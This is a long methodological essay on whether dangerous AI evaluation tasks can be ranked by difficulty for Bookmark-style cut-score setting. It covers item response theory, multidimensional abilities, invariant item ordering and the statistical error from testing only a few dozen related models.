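# Can dangerous AI tasks be put in a stable order of difficulty? Dimensionality and small samples in Bookmark standard setting

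## How the Bookmark method works and what it would need from AI tests

In educational testing, standard setting is the process of choosing cut scores, the points on a test's scale that separate one category of test taker from the next, such as fail from pass or "basic" from "proficient". Usually a panel of experts recommends a cut score and a public body adopts it. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, borrow a distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. A performance standard is the concept of the lowest level of performance that is good enough for some purpose, and a passing score is the point on the scale that represents that level. Standard-setting methods are ways of turning a performance standard into a passing score.

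The Bookmark method is one of the most common standard-setting methods in American schools. Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced it in 1996, and within seven years 31 US states had used it. Panelists receive a booklet of the test's questions in order of difficulty and place a bookmark where a barely qualified student would stop being likely to succeed.

Developers of advanced AI face a similar problem. Many have promised to strengthen their safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and they run their models on suites of test tasks to find out whether that point has come. They need a way to translate the wording of the promise into a test score. A bookmark in a list of tasks ordered by difficulty could provide one, if the tasks have such an order. That is less certain than it is for school tests, because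 dangerous tasks may draw on several abilities at once, there are only a few dozen highly capable models to attempt them, and results change with the software around the model.

### From test results to a cut score

Before any panel meets, a testing programme gives its questions, or items, to a large sample of students and records the results in a response matrix, a table with one row per student and one column per item. Statisticians then fit an item response theory (IRT) model to the table, which gives the chance that a given student solves a given item. Fitting the model produces an ability for each student and a difficulty for each item, all on a single scale. Estimating the items' properties from a sample is called calibration.

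Staff then assemble the ordered item booklet, one item to a page, easiest first. The South Carolina Department of Education used 49 items for its third-grade reading test, including some from an older test to fill gaps in the range of difficulty (*2017 grade 3 reading SC READY standard setting report*, 2017). Smarter Balanced, a consortium of US states with shared tests in mathematics and English, required more than 70 pages in each booklet for its October 2014 panels (*Achievement Level Setting Final Report*, 2015).

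Panelists first form a picture of the borderline test taker, the student who only just belongs in a category. They work from written descriptions of what students in that category know and can do, and they take the test themselves. Each panelist then goes through the booklet from the front and asks whether the borderline student would be likely to solve the item on each page. "Likely" means with at least a fixed probability, called the response probability, which is most often two thirds. The panelist places the bookmark in front of the first item where the student's chance drops below that figure.

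Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, describes the usual schedule. At least 18 panelists, and preferably 24, sit in groups of five to seven. They place a first bookmark independently, see where the others in their group have put theirs, discuss the items between the lowest and the highest bookmark, and place a second. Before the third round the organisers show the whole room what share of real students would land in each category under the second-round bookmarks. The median of the third-round bookmarks is final, and the scale position of the item just before it becomes the cut score. (Conventions differ on this last step: Cizek and colleagues convert each panelist's bookmark to a scale position and take the mean.)

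### The formulas behind the booklet

The simplest IRT model in use is the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance of success, which is one half when ability equals difficulty. The unit of the scale is called the logit because the formula can be rewritten so that the natural logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P), equals ability minus difficulty. Gaining one logit of ability multiplies a test taker's odds of success on every item by about 2.7.

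A response probability of two thirds means odds of two to one, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. So a test taker needs an ability 0.69 logits above an item's difficulty to have a two-thirds chance of solving it. That higher point is the item's location, and locations are what the panel's bookmarks turn into. (Cizek and colleagues give 0.708, because they round two thirds to 0.67 before taking the logarithm.)

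The two-parameter model adds a discrimination for each item, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

The location at two thirds is now the difficulty plus 0.69 divided by the discrimination. Many testing programmes also multiply the discrimination by 1.7, which only changes its units.

The choice of two thirds has some theory behind it. Lin cites Huynh, who argued for the point where a correct answer is most informative about ability, which is two thirds when guessing is left out. The Smarter Balanced and South Carolina programmes both used one half instead, where an item's location equals its difficulty and doesn't depend on its discrimination.

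### A five-item booklet

Suppose a Rasch calibration has given five items the difficulties in the second column.

| Page | Difficulty (logits) | Location at two thirds | Chance of success at the cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.81 | 92% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.09 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.79 | 45% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.69 | 25% |

Seven panelists end the third round with their bookmarks in front of pages 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The median bookmark is in front of page 4, so the cut score is the location of the item on page 3, an ability of 0.89 logits. A test taker exactly at the cut can expect to solve 3.1 of the five items, the sum of the last column. If the organisers had averaged the seven locations instead, the cut score would have been 1.04. If they had used a response probability of one half and received the same bookmarks, it would have been 0.2. In principle,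 panelists given a response probability of one half should move their bookmarks further back to compensate, but Lin reports that nobody knows how well panelists take the response probability into account when they decide.

The cut score is a level of ability, and the page number is used to find it. Cizek and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-point national reading test for 11-year-olds in Great Britain. Twelve panelists put the boundary of the lowest level at pages 2, 5 or 6 of a 50-page booklet. The resulting cut score was about 15 points, because a pupil with a two-thirds chance of answering the item on page 6 correctly also has some chance on every later page.

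Two items in the same booklet are slightly out of order. The item on page 5 has a difficulty of −2.28 and a discrimination of 0.53, and the item on page 6 has a difficulty of −2.20 and a discrimination of 0.61. Page 5 is easier by difficulty, but page 6 is easier at a response probability of 0.67, where its location is −1.52 and page 5's is −1.49. The two curves cross at an ability of about −1.68. Pupils below that point do better on page 5, and pupils above it do better on page 6. This cannot happen under the Rasch model, because all its curves have the same slope and an item that is easier for one test taker is easier for all. When discriminations differ, the order depends on who is taking the test, even if the test measures a single ability.

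In school tests, the choice of response probability usually has little effect on the order of items. Lin describes a study by Beretvas that compared the orders produced by response probabilities of one half, two thirds and four fifths, and found correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. But a cut score depends on the few items near the bookmark, and several of those could swap places even when the correlation across the whole booklet is high.

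### What the order rests on

Lin lists the assumptions that the method inherits from IRT. The main one is unidimensionality, which means that one ability accounts for the pattern of successes and failures. Another is local independence, which means that among test takers of equal ability, success on one item does not help predict success on another. This lets the model multiply the probabilities for separate items. The last is that a failure reflects the difficulty of the item and not a shortage of time. If one of these assumptions fails badly, Lin writes, the cut score may not be robust.

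Calibration also needs many test takers. About 2,000 randomly chosen students try out each of Smarter Balanced's performance tasks, which are sets of three to six linked items, according to *Chapter 4 Test Design* in the consortium's 2022–23 technical report. Smarter Balanced's *2014* notice puts the total number of students in that year's field test at more than 4.2 million, and the consortium used a subset of their results to set its first cut scores.

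Panelists receive the booklet in a fixed order, with no indication of this uncertainty, and the usual measure of error also assumes that the order is fixed. Lin reports standard errors for Bookmark cut scores of only 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations of the scale. These are calculated by comparing the medians of small groups that all worked from the same booklet, so they measure how far the groups agree. An error in the order would affect every group alike and would not change the standard error.

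Experts sometimes object to the order of items. After the panels for Alaska's high school graduation exam, 15% of the panelists disagreed to some degree with the sequence and another 14% were neutral. The standard remedy is to discuss why each item is harder than the one before, but in one study that Lin cites, the discussion did not resolve the disagreement. The organisers can reasonably answer that the data outweigh a teacher's impression, but only because they have results from 2,000 students for each item.

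### From students to AI systems

In principle, the Bookmark method is simple to apply to AI. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats nearly all AI evaluation as a response matrix, with systems in the rows and tasks in the columns.

| Bookmark method | School test | Test of dangerous AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A question | A task, scored as solved or not solved |
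| Test taker | A student | A system: a model with its scaffold and its budget |
| Borderline test taker | A student only just "proficient" | A system only just able to give the dangerous help |
| Panel | Teachers and other educators | Specialists in biology, cybersecurity or AI |
| Cut score | The lowest ability that counts as "proficient" | A capability trigger |

The scaffold is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools, memory and retries. The budget is the limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes), turns, time or money for one attempt. Both count as part of the test taker because they affect which tasks the model solves. A capability trigger is a level of measured capability, set in advance, that obliges a developer or regulator to act.

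Several rows of the table leave out difficulties. Teachers have met many borderline students, but specialists in biological weapons may never have seen a borderline AI system, because a trigger is meant to be in place before one arrives. They would have to imagine its abilities from a description.

The response probability also changes meaning. A student normally meets an item once, whereas an evaluator or an attacker can run a system on the same task a hundred times and observe the success rate. A system that succeeds on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If failures do the attacker little harm and the attacker can recognise a success, a response probability of two thirds looks too high, and a panel might prefer one tenth. This change would shift every location down by the same amount under the Rasch model, without changing the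 order, but it could change the order under the two-parameter model, as happened with pages 5 and 6 of the British booklet.

The feedback in the third round shows a school panel the share of students in each category, but it would show an AI panel which existing models would meet the proposed trigger, some of which might already be on sale. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which score ranges would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those ranges before or after running the test. A Bookmark panel that followed the school schedule would have to report that it chose them partly after.

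The IRT assumptions are harder to satisfy too. Some cybersecurity suites divide a long task into subtasks, and a system that fails the second may never reach the fifth, so counting the subtasks as separate items would break local independence. If the budget is tight, scores also depend on how fast a system works. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that in interactive tasks, what a system faces at each step depends on what it did earlier, so the task may not have a fixed difficulty independent of the system.

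The matrix has few rows. The lab's collection has results from only 8 models on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Two larger sets of agent results cover software repair (134 systems on 500 tasks) and command-line work (128 systems on 89 tasks). For WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the collection has the questions but no results by model. Matrices can also have nonrandom gaps. On LiveCodeBench, a growing set of programming problems, developers tested older models only on the earlier problems. Newer models tend to be stronger, so the later problems have stronger test takers, and a calibration that ignored this could mistake a hard problem for an easy one.

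### How developers word their thresholds

Written policies mostly refer to capability thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines these as specific capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk without mitigation, and distinguishes them from risk thresholds, which concern the harm itself. The practical reason for preferring capability thresholds, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk.

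METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the policies. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy such weapons. OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry required "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold was uplift to actors with low to medium resources, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. Microsoft stated that its thresholds were qualitative to allow flexibility. xAI and the smaller developer Magic relied more on numerical benchmarks.

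In Kane's terms, most of these are performance standards without passing scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively for all risks. Anthropic did not indicate how it would measure even the most precise threshold, which concerned the acceleration of AI research. Regulation pushes developers towards numerical thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but the passage that METR quotes does not require numbers.

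Developers do use numbers when they turn a threshold into evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract, and describes choosing a pass condition on a set of evaluations that a model should meet some safe distance before it reaches the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives examples of thresholds, such as a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or a human level such as that of a high-school student. A count treats all the vulnerabilities on the list as interchangeable, whereas a bookmark would use the differences between them and leave a record of why the panel drew the line where it did.

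No published study appears to have asked a panel to mark an ordered item booklet of dangerous-capability tasks, so what follows is a possible use of the method. The closest proposal is *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance (10%, for example), plots a system's success rate against task difficulty, and takes the difficulty at which the curve crosses the chosen rate as the system's capability level. With a 10% success rate, that difficulty is 2.2 logits above the system's ability in a Rasch model. The Bookmark method uses the same arithmetic in reverse, to get from a task to an ability. Irregular's method has no panel to decide which difficulty is dangerous, but like the Bookmark method, it needs task difficulty to mean the same thing for every system.

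### Two demands on the order

For a bookmark in a list of AI tasks to work, the order of the list must therefore meet two conditions. First, it must be the same for all the systems the trigger will apply to, including models not yet trained and old models in new scaffolds. If task A is easier than task B for one family of models and harder for another, a bookmark between them means different things for the two families. Second, evaluators must be able to work out the order from the systems they can test today, which are few and often closely related, and some of which fail all of the hardest tasks.

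Either demand can fail without the other. A common order might exist while eight systems are too few to reveal it, in which case more test results would help. Or an evaluator with thousands of systems might estimate an average order very precisely and find that it holds for hardly any individual system. More results of the same kind would then only increase confidence in the wrong order.

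## Why tasks that need several abilities may have no single order

Breaking into a company's network takes programming skill and knowledge of how companies run their networks. Producing a pathogen takes knowledge of biology and the ability to plan laboratory work and fix it when it goes wrong. The difficulty of such a task depends on which of these abilities a system has, so two systems with different strengths can have opposite orders of difficulty for the same pair of tasks, but an ordered item booklet can list the tasks in only one order.

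### Abilities that make up for each other

Psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, handle several abilities by giving each item a weight for each one. With two abilities, t1 and t2, the formula is

logit P = a1 × t1 + a2 × t2 − d

where logit P is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, a1 and a2 are the item's weights, and d sets its overall difficulty. Psychometricians call this model compensatory, because a surplus of one ability makes up for a shortage of the other. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, give the example of an item with both weights equal to 1 and d equal to zero. Test takers with abilities (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2) all have a 50% chance of solving it.

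For example, two tasks could both have d = 1. Task A mostly needs programming, with weights of 1.5 for programming and 0.3 for laboratory knowledge. Task B mostly needs laboratory knowledge, and its weights are reversed.

| System | Programming | Laboratory knowledge | Chance on A | Chance on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming specialist | 2 | 0 | 88% | 40% |
| Laboratory specialist | 0 | 2 | 40% | 88% |
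| Generalist | 1 | 1 | 69% | 69% |

Subtracting the formula for B from the formula for A leaves 1.2 × (t1 − t2). A is therefore easier for a system that is better at programming than at laboratory knowledge, and B is easier when the reverse is true. Because the order depends only on the difference between the two abilities, improving both by the same amount would not change it.

A one-ability model gives each task a single difficulty, so which task comes first depends on the mix of systems in the sample. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the tasks on 20 programming specialists and 10 laboratory specialists, which on average solve A 72% of the time and B 56% of the time. A Rasch calibration with no missing results orders tasks by success rate, so A comes first. With 10 programming specialists and 20 laboratory specialists, B comes first. With 15 of each, both tasks have a success rate of 64%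 and appear side by side in the booklet, although B is 2.4 logits harder than A for every programming specialist and the reverse is true for every laboratory specialist.

There is a formula for where an item lands when someone fits one ability to data that come from two. Ackerman and Ma take it from work by Camilli in 1992. In the notation used here it is

difficulty on the single scale = (d − a1 × m1 − a2 × m2) / (a1 × w1 + a2 × w2)

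The weights and d are properties of the item, and m1 and m2 are the average abilities of the group that took the test. The shares of the two abilities in the single scale, w1 and w2 (scaled so that their squares add up to one), depend on the group and on the weights of all the items in the test. If the shares are equal and the group averages one logit in programming and zero in laboratory knowledge, A has a difficulty of −0.39 and B has a difficulty of 0.55. In a group with the opposite averages, A has a difficulty of 0.55 and B has a difficulty of −0.39.

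Ackerman and Ma apply the formula to an illustrative test of 19 invented items, which are identical except that their weights shift in equal steps from the first ability alone to the second ability alone. In a group that is stronger on the first ability, the estimated difficulties rise from −2.82 for the item that needs only the first ability to −1.41 for the item that needs only the second. In a group that is stronger on the second ability, those two values swap, and the order of the whole booklet reverses. Ackerman and Ma stress that no real test looks like this, because the items of a real test usually have fairly similar weights.

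A hazard suite could resemble the invented test more than a school examination does. Developers usually set separate triggers for biology and cybersecurity, which narrows the range of abilities each suite tests. But a biology suite may contain recall questions, troubleshooting of failed experiments and long planning tasks, and unlike school examination questions, these were not written for pupils who had followed one curriculum.

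### Tasks that require every ability

In an additive model, enough of one ability can always make up for a lack of the other. This is implausible for an attack that fails if any of its stages fails. For example, an excellent exploit does not help an intruder if the defenders notice the intrusion in the first minute.

A non-compensatory model multiplies the chances for the separate abilities. In its simplest form each ability has its own difficulty:

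P = [1 / (1 + exp(−(t1 − b1)))] × [1 / (1 + exp(−(t2 − b2)))]

If a system's second ability is two logits below the difficulty of the stage that needs it, the system passes that stage 12% of the time, so its chance on the whole task can't be higher than that, however good it is at the first stage. In the additive example with both weights equal to 1, a system with a second ability of −2 and a first ability of 6 would succeed 98% of the time.

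The order of tasks can change in this model even when a system's chance of success rises on every task. Suppose task C has a hard break-in (difficulty 1) and easy concealment (−1), while task D has an easy break-in (−1) and hard concealment (1). A system with an ability of 2 at breaking in and 0 at concealment solves C 53% of the time and D 26% of the time. A new version with the same ability at breaking in but an ability of 4 at concealment solves C 73% of the time and D 91% of the time. The order reverses because the old version was weaker at concealment, which is harder in D, and the new version is weaker at breaking in, which is harder in C.

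If all current systems have the same bottleneck, their results will look one-dimensional, because the order of the tasks will depend on how hard that one stage is in each task. This order would last until a developer removed the bottleneck. The order would then depend on whichever stage stopped systems next.

Some models replace the continuous abilities with skills that a test taker either has or lacks. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe an "AND gate", where a task requires all of several skills, and an "OR gate", where any one of them is enough. Each task also has one probability that a system with the required skills slips and another that a system without them guesses correctly. Hazardous tasks could be of both types. The stages of one attack form an AND gate, while several independent routes to the same harmful result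 form an OR gate.

Jo and Wilson also fitted different statistical models to the same results, from seven open language models on eight types of language and reasoning task. Under an AND-gate model, the systems' estimated social reasoning was low, because that was the only way to account for their failures at recommending films. Under a second model, which allowed for a lack of world knowledge, the estimates were markedly higher. The abilities that explain the successes and failures can't be read from the results alone. An evaluator has to identify them from knowledge of the tasks, and specialists may disagree.

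Items may also lack a common order when skills are treated as simply present or absent. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) gives an example in which one item is harder than another for examinees who lack a skill but easier for those who have it. This can happen when an item is hard to guess correctly without the skill but also hard to get wrong with it. The paper's proposed model prevents such reversals by restricting how items may differ.

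### When one order holds for everyone

Unequal discriminations can upset the order even if the tasks measure a single ability, as pages 5 and 6 of the British booklet did on a small scale. The location of an item under the two-parameter model is

location = b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

where b is the difficulty, a is the discrimination and p is the response probability. Take one item with a = 0.5 and b = 0, and another with a = 2 and b = 0.5.

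| Response probability | Location of the first item | Location of the second item |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Two thirds | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The items swap places, and they move much further than the two pages in the British booklet. Their curves cross at an ability of 0.67, where the chance of success on either item is 58%.

A booklet needs a property that psychometricians call invariant item ordering. Sijtsma and Hemker (1998), in *Nonparametric polytomous IRT models for invariant item ordering*, define it for items measuring one ability. The items have this property if they can be numbered so that, at every level of the ability, the expected score on each item is no higher than on the next. For items scored as solved or not solved, the expected score is the chance of success, so the curves plotting each item's chance of success against ability may touch but not cross. With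 several abilities, the same inequality has to hold for every combination of abilities that a test taker might have.

The usual models determine whether items have a common order before anyone looks at the data. *Do items order?* (2020) points out that items always have one under the Rasch model, whatever their difficulties, and never have one under the two-parameter model, because two curves with different slopes must cross somewhere. An evaluator who fits a Rasch model to a hazard suite and takes the order from it has therefore assumed the common order that the booklet needs. The paper develops models in which the data can count for or against a common order. Even when curves cross, they may do so at an ability outside the range of real test takers. If two items have discriminations of 1 and 1.1 and difficulties of 0 and 1, their curves cross at an ability of 11 logits, which no test taker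 will have.

The condition can be checked without either model. To compare two items, the analyst groups the test takers by their score on all the other items and checks whether the same item is easier in every group. *The Crit coefficient in Mokken scale analysis* illustrates this with a questionnaire about coping with industrial smells. Keeping the windows closed had the same order of popularity relative to complaining to the producer in every group, but its order relative to searching for the source of the smell varied between groups.

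Such reversals are normal. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021), in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*, write that an invariant order is "rarely achieved for the whole set of items". They consider it a mistake to rank items by estimated difficulty when the curves cross. They examined 759 patients' answers to 15 statements about climbing stairs. Most of the statements came in pairs, one about a problem going up and the other about the same problem going down. The full set had no invariant order, but five of the six pairs came close to one. The sixth pair, about climbing in a different way from other people, had a different rank among the low-scoring patients.

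A booklet might work with tasks grouped into broad bands even where it could not work with single pages. A panel would place its bookmark between bands, which would lose some precision. The stair-climbing data offer only modest encouragement for AI tasks because they come from people with fairly similar complaints.

### Abilities that rise together

Testing companies use one-ability models even though they know that their examinations measure several abilities. Their main defence is essential unidimensionality, which means that a test measures exactly one major ability and any others are too minor to matter. A reading test can draw on vocabulary, general knowledge and patience, and a single score may still be useful if children who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others.

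A one-ability model fitted to a test of several abilities measures a weighted average of them, called the reference composite. The weights depend on the test's items and on the group taking it. Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024), in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, note that simulations have confirmed this for many realistic tests. The approximation works well when the abilities correlate positively, but it can become unstable when they correlate negatively, as they might across AI systems if developers specialised their systems and gave up one ability for another.

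How well a composite preserves the order of tasks A and B depends on the gap between their d values. If B has the higher d, A is easier for a system with equal abilities. B is easier only for a system whose laboratory knowledge exceeds its programming by more than the gap in d divided by 1.2. The table gives the share of systems for which B is easier, assuming that both abilities follow a normal distribution with the same average and a standard deviation of one logit.

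| Correlation between the abilities | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 28% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 0.4% | almost none |

When abilities are strongly correlated, tasks that are far apart in difficulty tend to keep their order, but close neighbours can still swap places. These swaps arguably do little harm. The tasks have almost the same location on the composite scale, so it hardly matters which of them the bookmark follows. On this view, a booklet needs only a reliable coarse order, which abilities that rise together can provide.

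The order of difficulty can change from one group of systems to another only if the tasks need different mixes of abilities and the systems have different balances of strengths. Ackerman and Ma similarly say that it takes a "perfect storm" of both differences at once for items to favour one group of students.

They also show how far a single unusual item can move in the order. In a ten-item test, nine items measure almost only the first ability and the tenth measures almost only the second. Two groups have the same average on the first ability but are two standard deviations apart on the second. The tenth item's estimated difficulty differs between the groups by more than 3.6 units, enough to move it from one end of the order to the other. In a hazard suite, the tenth item might be the one task that requires the system to mislead a human.

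Another weakness of the composite is that high and low scores mean different things when the hard items need a different ability from the easy ones. Liao and colleagues simulated 10,000 test takers answering 40 items, 20 for each of two abilities, and fitted a one-ability model. When the two sets of items were equally difficult, both abilities had about the same weight throughout the scale. When the second set was much harder, the weights changed along the scale. Even when the abilities had a correlation of 0.8, the weight of the first fell from 0.61 in the lower half of the scale to 0.34 in the upper half, while the weight of the second rose from 0.35 to 0.62.

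The same thing happened with real data from more than 75,000 American children in kindergarten and first grade. The easy items on their reading test required naming letters, and the hard ones required decoding words and filling in blanks. The weight of letter recognition fell from 0.44 in the lower half of the scale to 0.16 in the upper half, while the weight of decoding rose from 0.72 to 0.92. On a 101-item graduate admissions test that Ackerman and Ma examined, differences among low scores mostly reflected one ability, those among middle scores reflected another, and those among the highest scores reflected the first one again.

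A bent scale can work for children because nearly all of them learn letters before words. Liao and colleagues cite Carlson's earlier argument that a single scale can still be reasonable if the test takers' abilities lie close to the curve. For AI systems, this depends on how developers train them. If more data and computing power improve every ability in roughly the usual proportions, new systems will stay near the curve and the old order will hold.

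A training method that improves one ability much more than the others could break the order. Suppose task A keeps its d of 1 and task B has a d of 3. A generalist with both abilities at 1 solves A 69% of the time and B 23% of the time, a gap of two logits, so B comes well after A in the booklet. If a developer then finds a way to raise laboratory troubleshooting to 3, with programming unchanged, the new system solves A 80% of the time and B 86% of the time, which makes B slightly easier than A for that system.

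The evaluator could not have foreseen this from the earlier results. If each system's two abilities are equal in the calibration sample, at some level t, the formula for both tasks becomes 1.8 × t − d. This is a one-ability model with equal discriminations, which is the Rasch model after a change of units. The data would pass any test for unidimensionality, with any number of systems, even though each task uses two abilities. Factor analysis can show whether the abilities of existing systems have risen together, but they may not do so under the next training method.

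Sometimes progress makes the order more stable instead. Ackerman and Ma describe a mathematics test made of story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. It measures both reading and mathematics among fourth graders, because some of them cannot read the problems well, but mostly mathematics among fifth graders who read well enough. Similarly, a cybersecurity suite given to early models may partly test whether they can operate a command line. Once all the systems can do this easily, that ability stops affecting the order, and an order calibrated on the early models should be replaced.

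### What school examinations suggest

Large reversals are mathematically possible, but that does not establish how common they are. School examinations have provided some evidence, because analysts can estimate item locations in several ways from the same results and compare the booklets that each method produces.

Beretvas made such a comparison in 2004, deriving Bookmark locations under different item response models. Lin reports correlations from this work of 0.93 to 0.99 between item orders at different response probabilities. If these are rank correlations, the root-mean-square displacement per item in a 50-item booklet is about two pages at 0.99 and more than five at 0.93. This measure gives large moves extra weight. A shift of two pages would rarely matter for a cut score, but a shift of five could, particularly where neighbouring items are far apart on the scale.

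Another reanalysis concerned a test in which groups of questions shared a reading passage. The organisers of the original panel had ordered the booklet with the Rasch model, and the experts disagreed about the order. Questions on the same passage also depended on one another, which violates the model's assumption of local independence.

The reanalysis recalculated the locations under two more complex models. The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success to the two-parameter model, to allow for guessing. The bifactor model has one general ability that affects performance on every item and a separate ability for each passage that affects performance only on questions about that passage. The Rasch, three-parameter and bifactor models produced very similar orders once the analyst excluded items that were both very difficult and weakly discriminating.

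For the rest of the test, this is good evidence that the choice of statistical model mattered little. It is weaker evidence that one order holds for every kind of test taker, because all three models described the same students. A generalist AI system and a specialist one may differ more than two children from the same school system do. Fitting another statistical model to the generalists would not reveal that difference.

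The items that moved most between models were not the ones whose positions the experts disputed most, so a better model would not have resolved their disagreement. An AI panel's objections to the order might be an equally poor guide to which tasks need an unusual ability.

Excluding the hardest items is the part of this result that would be most harmful to copy in a hazard suite. In a school test, "proficient" usually lies in the middle of the booklet, so removing a few of the hardest items has little effect on it. But a capability trigger set in advance lies among the hardest tasks, near or beyond the limit of what the best existing systems can do.

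Weak discrimination is also ambiguous. The task may be faulty, for example because its scoring program rejects correct solutions, or it may be sound but measure an ability that the rest of the suite mostly leaves out. In Ackerman and Ma's 19-item example, every item measured its own mix of abilities equally well. When the group varied more on one ability than on the other, the items' estimated discriminations on the single scale still ranged from 0.34 to 0.72, and the lowest values belonged to items whose mix was furthest from the composite. Dropping hard tasks that discriminate weakly could therefore remove the ones that would reveal a new kind of specialist. Evaluators would have to inspect each of these tasks, repair or discard the faulty ones, and keep the sound ones even if they have no stable place in the order.

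## How precisely a few dozen systems can order tasks

Even if a set of dangerous tasks has one order of difficulty that holds for every system, chance will put many neighbouring tasks in the wrong order when only 30 AI systems are tested. Chance hardly affects the order of items in a school booklet, where each item has results from 2,000 students.

### The error in a task's difficulty

Each system in a group has some chance p of solving a given task, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of successes. If the evaluator already knows the systems' abilities, the Rasch estimate of the task's difficulty is the value at which the expected number equals the observed number. If a few systems get lucky, the observed number rises and the task looks easier than it is.

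The size of this error depends on how much the count varies by chance and how strongly the expected count responds to difficulty. The variance of the count is the sum of p(1 − p) over the systems. The same sum also measures the response, because each small increase in difficulty lowers p at a rate of p(1 − p) per logit. Dividing the standard deviation of the count by the response gives the standard error of the difficulty:

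standard error = √(sum of p(1 − p)) / (sum of p(1 − p)) = 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p))

If 30 systems each have a probability p = 0.5 of succeeding at a task, the sum of p(1 − p) over the systems is 7.5. The number of successes varies around 15 with a standard deviation of 2.7. At that point, the expected number of successes falls at a rate of 7.5 per logit of added difficulty, so the standard error of the task's estimated difficulty is 0.37 logits.

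The difference between two tasks' estimated difficulties includes the errors in both estimates, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single estimate, or 0.52 logits. If one task is really 0.3 logits harder than the other, the estimates come out in the wrong order about 28% of the time.

The order of hard tasks is less certain, because two or three successes carry little information. If each of the 30 systems has a 10% chance of solving a task, the sum falls to 2.7, the standard error rises to 0.61, and the estimates are in the wrong order about 36% of the time. An exact calculation gives a 29% chance that more systems solve the harder task and an 18% chance that the two tasks tie. A task that no system solves has no finite difficulty estimate.

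The table gives the same figures for other numbers of systems, including the eight in Stanford AIMS Lab's CyBench data and the 134 in its software repair data.

| Independent systems | Standard error, p = 50% | Wrong order, p = 50% | Standard error, p = 10% | Wrong order, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 38% | 1.18 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 28% | 0.61 | 36% |
| 134 | 0.17 | 11% | 0.29 | 23% |
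| 2,000 | 0.04 | about one in a million | 0.07 | 0.2% |

To get the chance of a wrong order down to 5%, an evaluator would need about 240 independent systems at a 50% success rate and about 670 at 10%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the abilities from the same results as the difficulties. If every system has tried every task, this doesn't affect the order, because the Rasch order is then the order of the success counts. If different systems have tried different tasks, errors in the estimated abilities cause errors in the estimated difficulties, and the table makes the order look more precise than it is.

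### Why related models count for less

The formula treats each system as an independent test taker. But developers release models in families, which share training data and methods, and many smaller models are modified copies of a few open ones. If one model in a family lacks knowledge that a task needs, the others probably lack it too, so testing them adds less information than testing unrelated models would.

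Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They divide the sample size by the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. Thirty models in six families of five, with a within-family correlation of 0.3, have a design effect of 2.2, so they provide about as much information as 14 independent models.

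| Within-family correlation | Effective number of systems | Wrong order, p = 50% | Wrong order, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 28% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 31% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 35% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 37% | 42% |

Adding more models from the same families helps only up to a limit. If models within a family have a correlation of 0.3, six families can never provide more information than 20 independent systems, however many models each family contributes.

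The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and it may be too high. The relevant correlation is the one that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), language models seemed to succeed and fail together under a statistical model that gave every question the same difficulty. Much of this was because the same questions were easy or hard for all of them, and allowing for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations or reversed them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested up to 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than those of other models.

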